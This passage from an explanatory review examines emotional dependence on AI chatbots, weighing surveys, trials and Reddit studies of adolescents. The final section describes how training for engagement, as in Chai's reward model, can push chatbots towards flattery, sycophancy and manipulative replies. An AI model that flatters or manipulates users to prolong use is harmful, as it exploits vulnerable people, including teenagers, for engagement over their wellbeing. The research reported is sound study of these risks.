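Phang and colleagues then followed the heavy users over time, which is a more direct test of whether repeated use deepens the bond. For most, the share of conversations with emotional cues stayed flat or fell, but for a small group it rose steadily. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot's behaviour or events in these people's lives explained the rise, and their method would miss anyone who was dependent but didn't express it.

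Later figures from the companies also suggest that intense attachment is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With more than 800 million weekly users, the total given by Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025), that would be about 1.2 million people. (OpenAI gives the same percentage for users whose conversations explicitly indicate suicidal planning or intent, so the two are easy to confuse.)

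Small detection errors can badly distort estimates of something this rare. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million users are emotionally dependent, and that the detection software catches 900 of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. It will flag about 1,900 people, and more than half will be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says its figures may change materially. The software can also undercount, because it will miss a dependent user who only asks for recipes that week.

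Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that 2.9% of conversations with its assistant, Claude, met an emotional or psychological need, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. These figures count conversations rather than people. If someone has 99 conversations with Claude about spreadsheets and confides in it in one, only 1% of their conversations count as emotional, however much that one meant to them. Anthropic did not analyse individual users, which it says makes dependence difficult to study.

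Occasional emotional use of AI is much more common than frequent use. In a nationally representative sample that Kirk and colleagues surveyed before their trial, 33% said that they had turned to AI for emotional support, company or social contact at some point in the previous 12 months. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily, so a small minority account for most of this use.

### Can dependence grow out of ordinary tasks?

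Most of these people were using products not sold as companions. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that emotional reliance commonly begins when people use an assistant for practical help. Someone asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about the colleague who will receive it. The assistant responds warmly, the person is pleasantly surprised, and next time they go to it with the problem itself. Shi and colleagues compare this to a friendship at work, where two people collaborate before sharing anything personal.

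They add that each good experience makes the next one more likely, which they call path dependence. Because the chatbot is easier to reach than a friend, the person gradually stops contacting the friend.

Their main evidence comes from the 981-person ChatGPT trial, in which participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. After 28 days of personal conversations, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among participants with no set topic, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among those who discussed non-personal topics, such as how to budget.

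This supports path dependence better than it supports the idea that people stumble into personal conversations. The researchers told the people with the largest shift to have a personal conversation every day. The group whose use most resembled ordinary tasks barely changed, though it should have shown some sign of emotional reliance if practical help regularly led to it within a month. The best evidence for stumbling comes from the group with no set topic, since any personal conversations they had were their own idea.

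People can also change their preference without becoming dependent. Someone who finds ChatGPT helpful for talking through a row with their mother may sensibly decide to use it again. In the same trial, the assigned topic had no significant effect on emotional dependence. The shift would be more worrying if people actually confided less in their friends, but participants reported only what they would prefer.

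There is some evidence that people who go to a chatbot for help can come to rely on it emotionally. Anthropic noticed that in longer conversations, coaching or counselling occasionally turned into companionship, though it doesn't say how often. In the companion-app transcripts that Nguyen and colleagues examined, some users came to depend on the chatbot for advice after it had repeatedly supported them. One user wrote of feeling sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". But these people had chosen a companion app in the first place. Researchers could test the idea better by following new users of a general-purpose assistant who start by using it only for work or homework, and recording when, if ever, they begin to confide in it.

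## Why might children and teenagers be more susceptible than adults?

The trials of repeated use excluded minors, so the case that children and teenagers are more susceptible than adults rests largely on general research in developmental psychology. Young children find it hard to tell simulated feelings from real ones, and teenagers are unusually sensitive to how other people respond to them. Either could strengthen a bond with a chatbot, but researchers have hardly begun to test whether the same chatbot affects minors more than adults.

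### Young children and simulated feelings

In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025), Kim, Chin and colleagues had 23 children aged 5 and 6 make up stories with Fluffo, an animated red panda that ran on GPT-4. They then asked each child yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and the child's parent could do, and scored the answers out of 5. For feelings such as happiness and sadness, Fluffo averaged 3.57 and parents 4.86. For knowing and learning, Fluffo averaged 4.44 and parents 4.85.

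Some of these answers were reasonable, since Fluffo did incorporate what the children told it into the story. The researchers had introduced Fluffo as a character who lived in the nearby mountains, so a child who said that Fluffo could be sad may have been playing along, as they might if someone asked about Winnie-the-Pooh. The study did not include older children or adults for comparison.

Older children often know that a chatbot is a machine and treat it as a companion anyway. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026), a review of 35 studies of under-18s, calls this "dual consciousness". A child might explain that humans programmed the chatbot and then ask about its favourite colour. Making the chatbot look less human may not help much, because in ten of the studies children anthropomorphised characters such as trees, emus and cartoon cats.

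Jayathilake and Ma also sorted the findings by stage of development. Children from about age 7 recognised disclaimers such as "As an AI language model", but the review contains no sign of this in younger children. Such a disclaimer won't protect five-year-olds if they can't understand it. However, only two of the 35 studies reported that children recognised disclaimers, and few included anyone under 6, so researchers may not have looked for this in younger children. Most of the studies were also short and used educational chatbots, so they are a poor guide to what happens when a child talks to a companion chatbot for months.

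### Teenagers, peers and self-control

In early adolescence, children start to care less about their parents' opinions and more about their peers'. *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence* describes an experiment in which people rated how risky various situations were, saw other people's ratings and could then change their own. Other people's ratings had less influence on older participants. Most age groups moved more towards adults' ratings, but young adolescents moved more towards teenagers'.

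A companion app can easily give a character the voice of a 14-year-old who is always pleased to hear from the user. If young teenagers respond to that character as they would to a classmate, its approval could matter a lot to them. They may care less about its opinion, though, because a chatbot can't spread a rumour or leave them out of a party, which is part of why classmates' opinions matter. Sensitivity to peers might even make a chatbot's praise seem worthless compared with one friendly message from a peer whose opinion they value.

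Teenagers may also be more susceptible because their self-control is still developing. In *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, a synthesis of research and expert opinion, Neugnot-Cerioli (2026) explains that sensitivity to rewards matures earlier than the brain systems that support impulse control and planning. Teenagers can reason well in calm conditions but are more likely to take risks when emotions, immediate rewards or other people's reactions are involved. A 15-year-old may know they have school in the morning and still answer a chatbot character's message at 1 a.m. The same reasoning applies to games and social media, so it doesn't show that chatbots are harder to stop using than either.

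Younger teenagers may also understand AI less well. *Teens, Tech, and Talk* (Vanhoffelen, Vandenbosch and Schreurs, 2025) surveyed 303 Belgian secondary-school pupils in 2023 about My AI, Snapchat's chatbot. Younger pupils were more likely to have used it and reported more positive emotions afterwards. The researchers suggest that older pupils are better at recognising that the chatbot isn't human, but the survey didn't measure pupils' understanding of AI. Positive emotions were also infrequent, averaging 2.04 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often).

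It is hard to tell from teenagers' posts what they believe about chatbots. *AI Is Turning Too Human (2026)* quotes one who wrote that ChatGPT "got mad at me" and asked whether AIs were becoming conscious, and another who objected that it was talking "like it's a person bro". Such remarks don't necessarily mean that a teenager is attached to a chatbot or thinks it is sentient.

### What arguments with friends teach

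In a 2026 commentary in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*, Thao Ha of Arizona State University and four co-authors argue that teenagers who take their problems to chatbots may miss out on learning how relationships work. According to ASU News, they identify two risks. In "relational displacement", a teenager talks to a chatbot instead of having a difficult conversation with a friend, parent or partner. In "maladaptive relational learning", the teenager comes to expect people to reply as quickly and agree as readily as a chatbot does.

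Suppose two 13-year-olds fall out because one didn't invite the other to a birthday party. To make up, the host has to raise the subject, listen to the friend's criticism, apologise, and wait to see whether the friend forgives them. Neugnot-Cerioli explains that this might be useful because when a friend reacts differently from what a teenager expected, the mismatch prompts the teenager to revise their assumptions and try something else. A chatbot that takes the host's side doesn't give them that prompt.

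Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* adds that a chatbot can disagree with a child but has no needs of its own for the child to consider. De Freitas points out that some companion chatbots do act hurt or lonely. However, a user who finds this tiresome can delete the character without consequences.

The argument that young people are more susceptible may be strongest for first romances. Most adults who flirt with a chatbot know from experience that partners get tired, disagree and want things for themselves. A 14-year-old who has never dated has less to compare it with. Ha and colleagues worry that unrealistic expectations could leave teenagers more vulnerable to rejection and dating violence. Jayathilake and Ma found romantic bonds with chatbots only among adolescents, but only one of the 35 studies they reviewed reported any. That study can't show how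 those teenagers later treated a boyfriend or girlfriend.

This argument is plausible, but the commentary presents no new data on what happens to teenagers. A chatbot reduces their social practice only if it replaces conversations with people rather than adding to them. Robb and Mann's survey supports both possibilities, since most teenage users spent more time with friends than with AI companions, but a third had discussed something serious with a companion instead of a person. *Artificial Intelligence Connectedness* makes a similar theoretical argument but limits the danger to teenagers who rely on a chatbot exclusively and for a long time.

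There is some experimental evidence that chatbots can teach the kind of lesson Ha and colleagues fear. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people surer of themselves and less willing to accept responsibility in a conflict. But one conversation can't show that someone has failed to develop a skill, and the finding isn't specific to teenagers.

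Chatbots might also give some teenagers practice they would otherwise lack. A shy 12-year-old can rehearse an apology before making it, and a teenager bullied by classmates may learn little from another argument. Ha and colleagues accept that AI could help teenagers who live in rural areas, are disabled or LGBTQIA+, or have little access to counselling. Ha is now recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study of how digital interactions affect their relationships. Following the same couples should help show whether technology use comes before or after relationship problems.

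### A warm chatbot and a plain-spoken one

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) is the best experiment on what draws young teenagers to a chatbot. The researchers registered their plan in advance and recruited 284 American parent-child pairs online. The children were 11 to 15 years old, with an average age of 13. Of these children, 94% had used a chatbot and 58% had used a companion app.

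Each parent and child read two conversations of almost the same length (175 and 179 words), in random order. In both, a student tells a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project, and decides to talk to the group. In the relational style, the chatbot speaks in the first person, expresses feelings and promises support ("I've got your back no matter what happens"). In the transparent style, it is still kind but more factual, and says that it has no feelings ("While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting").

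Among the adolescents, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot, 13.8% preferred the transparent one and 19.4% liked both equally. Parents, choosing for their child, were more cautious, with 53.4% preferring the relational chatbot, 28.8% preferring the transparent one and 17.8% liking both equally. These percentages leave out people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot, including 31 of the adolescents. Counting everyone, about 60% of the adolescents and half of the parents preferred the relational chatbot. The parents' answers show that many adults also think a warm chatbot is suitable for a 13-year-old.

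The table shows how the adolescents rated the two chatbots.

| Average rating by adolescents, from 1 to 5 | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |

Only the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant. That doesn't show that the two styles were equally helpful, and the gap in helpfulness (0.41 points) was larger than the gap in trust (0.31). Kim, Xie and Yang are therefore too confident when they say that adolescents found the styles similarly helpful and suggest that transparency could reduce anthropomorphism without making a chatbot less useful. The difference in trust was less robust than those in likeability, human-likeness and closeness when the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, such as how often adolescents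 used ChatGPT.

The human-likeness score also covered how realistic the chatbot seemed and how clearly it communicated, so a high score doesn't mean that an adolescent thought the chatbot had a mind. A chatbot could be warm and still say that it has no feelings, but the transparent chatbot in this experiment was both open about being an AI and cooler in tone, so the results can't separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of the tone.

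### Which adolescents preferred the warm style

Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot tended to have poorer relationships and more stress and anxiety. These were scored on scales where 50 is the average for a reference population and 10 points is one standard deviation. Parents rated family relationships at 46.6 for adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot and 51.9 for those who preferred the transparent one. In the adolescents' own reports, the first group averaged 55.8 for stress and 51.3 for anxiety, compared with 51.6 and 44.9 for the second. Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot also had poorer peer relationships, but only compared with those who liked both chatbots equally.

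Neugnot-Cerioli cites a British survey that fits the idea of social compensation. In the survey, 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that talking to a chatbot felt like talking to a friend, compared with 50% of those with special educational needs or certain health conditions.

However, "vulnerable" is a strong word for the adolescents in the experiment. Their average scores for family relationships and anxiety were close to the norm, and the contrast is partly because those who preferred the transparent chatbot were unusually calm. That group also had only about 35 members, so its averages are uncertain. Social isolation and parent-reported depression did not differ significantly between any two of the groups. As with other single surveys, the results can't show that poor relationships make a warm chatbot appealing.

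The participants also read someone else's conversation rather than chatting themselves. A line such as "I'm always here to listen" may be more moving when it answers a teenager's own bad day, or more irritating when it is repeated often. The experiment shows which style young adolescents find attractive, but it did not measure whether they would come to depend on it.

### Minors and adults on the same task

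Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial showed that warm chatbots appeal to adults too, so the adolescents' preference for the relational style is not evidence that they are especially susceptible. Age also made little difference among the 11- to 15-year-olds. Younger adolescents trusted the relational chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.15 between age and trust), but they did not see it as significantly more human-like.

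The closest thing to a direct comparison of children and adults is a study that used robots. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) asked people which of three lines matched another in length, a task that is easy to do alone. Some participants answered after three small humanoid robots, which all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. The 20 adults who sat with the robots did no worse than adults working alone, though another 20 made more mistakes when they sat with people who gave wrong answers. Among 43 children aged 7 to 9, those who sat with the robots were less accurate than those working alone, and 74% of their mistakes in the rounds where the robots were wrong matched the robots' answer.

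This result suggests that a machine can put social pressure on a child that an adult would resist. But the groups were small, and the children may have thought that the adult running the experiment expected them to agree with the robots. Later research is mixed. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* notes that children under ten tend to conform to robots while adults have resisted in many studies, whereas *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* cites other work in which adults conformed too. Agreeing with a robot about the length of a line is very different from becoming attached to a character, and none of this evidence is about sixteen-year-olds.

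The closest age comparison for chatbots is Greenwood and Shang's survey, which included no minors. People aged 18 to 24 used chatbots more than people aged 48 to 54 and found them slightly more comforting (3.50 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale), but not significantly easier to deal with than humans. The younger group was also lonelier and more anxious about relationships. The difference in comfort may have little to do with development, because people who grew up with messaging apps might still find chatbots as comforting at 50.

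A proper test would randomly assign both teenagers and adults to a warm or a cool version of the same chatbot, then compare the effect of warmth at each age:

extra susceptibility = (warm − cool among teenagers) − (warm − cool among adults)

Teenagers might give every chatbot higher scores than adults do, even if warmth affects both groups equally. Comparing how much warmth raises each group's scores avoids mistaking that tendency for greater susceptibility to warmth. If warmth raised closeness by 15 points among teenagers and 10 among adults, the teenagers' extra susceptibility would be 5 points. Kim, Xie and Yang may already have the data for a first attempt at this comparison, since the parents in their experiment rated both chatbots on the same scales as their children, but they analysed only the children's ratings.

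## What has research on minors found about dependence and harm?

Some teenagers say they can't stop talking to a chatbot, and unhappy teenagers are more likely than others to confide in one. Researchers don't yet know how many minors become dependent, or whether chatbots make unhappy minors feel worse. The evidence consists mainly of one study that followed schoolchildren over time, some large surveys and two collections of Reddit posts. It includes no month-long trial like the one Kirk and colleagues ran with adults.

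### Six months in Chinese schools

For *AI Technology panic* (2024), Huang, Lai and colleagues followed 3,843 Chinese pupils, with an average age of 13, from the spring to the autumn term of 2022. The pupils filled in paper questionnaires about depression, anxiety and dependence on AI. The researchers adapted the five dependence statements from questionnaires on smartphone addiction. One was "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence".

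The researchers surveyed the same pupils twice, so they could estimate the pair of equations described earlier, with distress and dependence in place of loneliness and chatbot use. Among pupils who were equally dependent in spring, those who were more depressed became more dependent by autumn. A one-standard-deviation difference in depression was associated with a difference of about 0.10 standard deviations in later dependence. For anxiety the figure was 0.08. Dependence in spring did not significantly predict depression or anxiety in autumn. Both estimates were 0.018, with a margin of error of about 0.03, so any average effect over those months was probably small.

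Pupils who used AI to escape their problems or to avoid being alone tended to become more dependent, while those who used it for fun or information did not. Distressed pupils were more likely to use AI for escape or company, but this explained only a small part of the link between distress and dependence.

Huang and colleagues conclude that "excessive panic" about AI dependence is unnecessary for now. But their results are a poor guide to companion chatbots, because the researchers asked pupils about AI in general, including voice assistants such as Siri. The definition they report giving pupils in spring 2022 mentions ChatGPT and its Chinese rival ERNIE Bot, neither of which was available then. Either the dates or the wording must be wrong, so it is hard to know what the pupils had in mind.

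The study's figures for dependence, 17% of pupils in spring and 24% in autumn, are also less alarming than they look. Pupils counted as dependent if their average answer was above 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). A pupil who leaned towards "disagree" on four statements (2) and towards "agree" on the fifth (3) would average 2.2 and count as dependent.

Like Folk and Dunn's panel of adults, the study can't rule out an outside cause, such as parents who separated over the summer. With only two surveys, researchers also can't distinguish a pupil who is always unhappy from one having a bad term. A third survey would let them compare each pupil with their own average. About 1,200 of the original 5,057 pupils missed the second survey, and they differed slightly from the others in depression, anxiety and dependence.

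This is the only longitudinal study of adolescent depression and anxiety that Nagata and colleagues discuss in their September 2026 review, which calls such evidence "especially limited". They suggest that distress leads to AI use more consistently than AI use leads to distress. That may be right, but for minors the claim relies heavily on one study of older technology.

Research on slightly older students suggests that chatbots could affect loneliness in two opposite ways. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed the same students three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots were later slightly less lonely, by about 0.9 points on a scale from 8 to 32 for each standard deviation of support. But they also became more anxious about dealing with people, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. If the same happens in 14-year-olds,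 a study that measures only the overall change in loneliness could miss both effects.

Researchers who advise South Korea's National Assembly argue that minors are more likely than adults to become addicted to chatbots, according to Financial News' *"Good job, I'm on your side"... AI that hooks children on emotions* (2026). They also argue that emotional dependence leads to distorted thinking, then isolation, then danger, and they called for new regulations. Testing this sequence would require following the same children over time.

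### Asking a chatbot for mental health advice

For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. They found that 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice, meaning advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. About 43% of these users, or 8% of the whole sample, did so at least monthly.

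The 19.2% includes many adults. The odds of having sought such advice were 3.65 times as high among 18- to 21-year-olds as among 12- to 14-year-olds, after adjusting for other characteristics. The odds are the share who did something divided by the share who didn't, so if 10% of the youngest group had sought advice, about 29% of the oldest group would have. The figure for minors alone is therefore lower than 19.2%, and could well be close to the 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds who told Robb and Mann that they got emotional support from a companion.

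RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) compares the result of RAND's survey with 13.1% in an earlier one, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*. Part of the apparent rise, almost half in less than a year, may come from a change in the question. The earlier survey asked only about feeling sad, angry or nervous, while RAND's added "stressed", which can also describe ordinary pressure before an exam. The two surveys also drew their respondents from different panels.

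Most users (63.3%) had told nobody. The medical news outlet AJMC (2026) reports that 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or doctor. These percentages come from roughly 190 people, so they could easily be off by seven points. McBain and colleagues think privacy may help young people who fear stigma, but also prevents adults from correcting bad advice. The secrecy isn't evidence of dependence, since many teenagers keep a diary without telling anyone.

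Respondents who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health had nearly twice the odds of using a chatbot for advice, so users weren't simply people without access to care. Some may have wanted help between appointments, or they may have had more serious problems and tried everything available. The survey can't show which explanation is right, partly because it had no questions about which chatbot people used or what they talked about.

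### Confiding and distress among Ontario pupils

A much larger survey covered 39,761 pupils in grades 4 to 12 in Ontario, Canada, between May 2025 and March 2026. About 21% had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or advice about relationships. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* reports that 57.7% of these pupils met the study's criteria for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the others. The pupils who had turned to chatbots were also lonelier and felt that they mattered less to other people.

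Serious problems were about twice as common among pupils who confided in AI. After the researchers adjusted for demographics, loneliness, feelings of mattering and use of AI for schoolwork, such problems were only 26% more common. Most of the gap was therefore associated with these other differences between the pupils. But if chatbots make some children lonelier, adjusting for loneliness would hide part of the harm.

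The raw figures also imply that about two-thirds of the pupils with serious emotional problems had not turned to a chatbot for support, so a parent or teacher who looks for distress only among children who confide in AI will miss most of it. Kamilla Bonnesen, who led the analysis, thinks confiding in AI may be a sign that a young person needs more human support. She says the results don't mean AI is causing the pupils' problems.

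### 318 posts about Character.AI

Surveys like these give little detail about what it is like when a teenager can't stop using a chatbot. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) draws on first-hand accounts from Reddit's main Character.AI forum. The team, mostly from Drexel University, searched posts from January 2023 to April 2025 for words such as "addict", "attach", "unhealthy" and "quit", and the phrase "I can't live without".

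After removing duplicates and posts that had been deleted, the team had 5,535 posts. A language model then picked out those that appeared to come from someone aged 13 to 17. In a test on 100 posts, its classifications matched one researcher's fairly well (a score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The model selected 497 posts. The team checked these by hand and kept 318, from 291 accounts.

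One researcher then labelled the posts and discussed the labels with the team. They used the six components described earlier to look for signs of addiction. The table gives the most common label for each component.

| Component | What teenagers described | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Frustration at using the app too much | 18.9% |
| Salience | Strong attachment to a character | 13.5% |
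| Withdrawal | Distress or annoyance at changes to the app | 6.9% |
| Relapse | Quitting and then coming back | 4.7% |
| Tolerance | Use that began casually and became serious | 4.1% |
| Mood modification | Using the app to feel better | 4.1% |

The more serious accounts include a teenager who skipped classes to use Character.AI and another who recorded 89 hours of screen time in a week. Others stopped drawing, slept badly or stopped answering their friends. In Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots*, Namvarpour says the patterns suggest "more than just frequent or enthusiastic use".

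That seems right for these teenagers, but the six components appeared across the whole collection of posts, and the study doesn't report how many individuals described all six. Some of the labels are also applied loosely. Being annoyed by an update isn't necessarily withdrawal, and only five posts described thinking about Character.AI after quitting. Another five described needing more and more time on it. These low numbers don't show that such symptoms are rare, because a teenager asking for advice about quitting has no reason to list every symptom.

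### Why they started and what helped them stop

About a quarter of the posts mentioned an emotional reason for using Character.AI, most often coping with stress or distress (39 posts) or loneliness (24). Several teenagers had created a parent figure to make up for one they lacked, and one started using the app after a break-up. Just over 5% of posts mentioned creativity or boredom. The researchers recorded no reason for the remaining posts, about 70%.

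This is very different from Robb and Mann's national survey, in which entertainment and curiosity were the most common reasons. Teenagers who start because they are unhappy may be more likely to develop problems. Or people who write about a problem online may tend to explain it by pointing to what was wrong in their lives. To tell which is right, researchers would need to compare these teenagers with others who started for the same reasons and had no difficulty stopping.

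Teenagers who wanted to cut down often described realising how the app was harming them (40 posts). One had spent a whole summer talking to AI instead of getting closer to a real relationship. Another 36 posts asked for advice on quitting, which shows that the posters wanted to stop but not that they did.

In 18 posts, teenagers used the app less once they had more company, for instance after making friends or starting to date. One saw no reason to role-play with a bot after getting a boyfriend. This fits the idea that the chatbot had been a substitute for missing company, though a teenager who was already recovering might also find it easier to make friends.

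Another 17 posts blamed stricter content filters, which had made conversations dull or even blocked hugs. But changes to the app distressed other teenagers, and six posts described trying similar services. Restrictions may therefore help some users leave but lead others to switch to a competitor.

### The larger Reddit study

In September 2026 two members of that team and another Drexel researcher, Tyler Chang, released a much bigger analysis, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026). They began with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities, covering general-purpose assistants as well as companions. They used keywords and a language model to select posts that seemed relevant to teenagers and their relationships with AI. The model then extracted quotations, and software checked that each one appeared word for word in the original post. This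 produced 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts.

The researchers used 1,000 posts to test how well the model identified teenage authors. When it labelled a post as a teenager's, the label was correct 95% of the time, but it missed 26% of the posts it should have found. Nobody could check the authors' real ages, and a mention of parents, teachers or exams counted as evidence, so the posts identified could easily include some by 19-year-olds living at home.

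Software grouped similar quotations, and the researchers interpreted the groups, arriving at 53 topics. Many repeat the earlier study's themes of attachment, neglected schoolwork and chatbots taking the place of people. In the new topics, some users complained that a character had turned romantic or sexual when they didn't want it to, and others worried about privacy or were upset when a service went down.

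Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that users feel the relationship is mutual because the chatbot responds to what they have just said, its memory gives the relationship a history, and its consistent personality makes it seem like a particular individual. Users who knew the AI was artificial still felt guilt, obligation and grief, much like the Chinese adults Chen and colleagues interviewed.

The researchers instructed the model to prioritise quotations about dependence, distress, loneliness and trouble at school, so those subjects were bound to feature heavily. The collection's size therefore doesn't make it a better guide to how common these problems are.

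### Why the posts can't be counted

If 1% of a million teenage users were dependent and 3% of those wrote about it on Reddit, there would be 300 posts. There would also be 300 if 10% were dependent but only 0.3% of those wrote about it. The researchers would see the same collection in both cases, though dependence would be ten times as common in the second.

Finding more posts doesn't solve this, because nobody knows what share of dependent teenagers write about it. A teenager had to post publicly, use one of the search terms and reveal something about their age to appear in either study. Someone who chats happily for half an hour after school has little reason to do that. But a dependent teenager who is too ashamed to tell anyone, or doesn't think there is a problem, won't appear either. Either sample could therefore contain too many dependent teenagers or too few, although searching for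 words like "addict" favours people in difficulty.

Selection can also distort the reasons teenagers give. If unhappy teenagers are more likely to write about their problems online, unhappiness will look like a common route into dependence even if it isn't.

The posts still show that some teenagers have tried repeatedly to quit, and they describe consequences that a standard questionnaire might leave out, such as giving up a hobby. Researchers could turn these descriptions into questions for a representative sample to estimate how common these experiences are.

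### What teenagers get out of it

In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 91.7% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it somewhat or very helpful. Unlike app-store reviews, this figure should include people who tried it once and gave up. RAND cautions that the ratings may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter users. A 13-year-old who feels better after being told they were right may not have received good advice, though feeling better has some value to a child who is upset late at night.

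Posts in both Reddit studies describe teenagers telling chatbots things they couldn't tell anyone they knew. One teenager wanted someone to talk to but lacked the courage to open up to people. Another, who had dropped out of school at 15 and seen many therapists, saw no reason to keep going until they found Character.AI. Without a chatbot, teenagers like these might confide in no one, while others might talk to a parent. Neither the posts nor the surveys show which is more common.

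Some teenagers in the larger Reddit study also used chatbots to explore their identity or rehearse difficult conversations, and some in Robb and Mann's survey practised social skills with a companion. A few of the Character.AI users became more creative offline, including one who was drawing a comic based on a story they had developed with the chatbot. None of these studies measured whether practising with a chatbot made teenagers better at talking to people.

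The evidence of benefit, much like the evidence of harm, relies on young people's self-reports, usually with no comparison group. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* acknowledges that some suicidal users find chatbots helpful for emotional connection, but warns that this doesn't show chatbots are clinically safe. Similarly, a teenager's statement that Character.AI ruined their grades doesn't show that the chatbot was the cause.

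### The studies nobody has done

A trial like Kirk and colleagues' would need parents and an ethics committee to let 14-year-olds talk to a warm chatbot every weekday for a month. In adults, the warmer versions increased attachment without improving emotional or social health, so it would be hard to argue that the children would benefit. Experiments like Kim and colleagues', in which adolescents only read conversations, avoid this problem but can't show whether anyone becomes dependent.

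A trial that reduces exposure would be easier to justify, like the one suggested earlier that rewards heavy users for cutting down. With teenagers, researchers could compare sleep, mood and time with friends. They would need to reduce use gradually and with support, since some of the Reddit users found sudden loss very upsetting.

Observational studies could also improve. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* recommends following young users over time, including high-risk adolescents such as those leaving a psychiatric ward. Researchers would record their chatbot use in detail and question them often enough to catch day-to-day changes in mood. They would also track whether participants got professional treatment, because using a chatbot might delay it.

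Chatbot companies hold detailed usage records that are hard for outside researchers to get. Character.AI can see when users log on and how long they stay, while outside researchers mostly depend on what teenagers remember or choose to post. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, for example, links emotional dependence on AI among adolescents to anxiety and emotional abuse. But the study had no usage logs and didn't measure how much participants used AI or whether it disrupted their lives.

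When Character.AI restricted open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, users who had just turned 18 kept their access, while those a few months younger lost it. Comparing the two groups before and after the change would come close to a randomised experiment, although some 17-year-olds had presumably claimed to be older. Researchers would need Character.AI's data on who used the app, how much and at what stated age.

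## How can training for engagement teach a chatbot to manipulate?

A chatbot can become manipulative without anyone planning it. If training rewards replies that keep people talking or win their approval, and flattery or bad advice has that effect on some people, training can push the model towards flattery and bad advice. Researchers have shown the whole process only with simulated users, but parts of it have happened in real products. Chai has described how it selected replies for engagement, and OpenAI thinks user ratings helped make one version of ChatGPT sycophantic.

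### Choosing the reply that keeps people talking

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research, the company behind the Chai app, made its chatbots more engaging. The company started with GPT-J, a small language model, and trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue had made it bland. It then built a reward model, a second model that scored possible replies by how likely the user was to carry on chatting.

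The reward model learned from up to 24 million examples in which the app had recorded what the user did next. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it. Nobody had to read or rate anything, which made the data almost free. For each new reply, the reward model estimated:

R(reply) = probability that the user carries on, given the conversation so far

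The chatbot itself stayed the same, but for each user message it generated several possible replies (usually four), and the app showed the one with the highest R.

Chai then ran A/B tests, which give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product. The reward model lengthened conversations by up to 70%. A 30-day test compared three reward models with a chatbot that had none. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button to get a new one, and the third whether both would happen.

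| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would raise that to about 13%.

The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back, so conversation length and return visits are different measures of engagement. Someone may keep replying to a character that annoys them, then not open the app the next day. Reward models trained on users' star ratings lengthened conversations much less, by between 1% and 10% in a separate test. About 84% of the ratings were the maximum four stars, which left little to learn from.

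Irvine and colleagues measured how much people used the app, not whether it was good for them or what the winning replies contained. Some of the improvement probably came from better writing, since picking the best of four replies from a small model would remove a lot of nonsense. But a reply gets the same label whatever the user's reason for staying. A reply that tells a tired 15-year-old to go to bed counts as a failure if they go, while one that picks a fight counts as a success if they stay up to argue.

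### Training on approval

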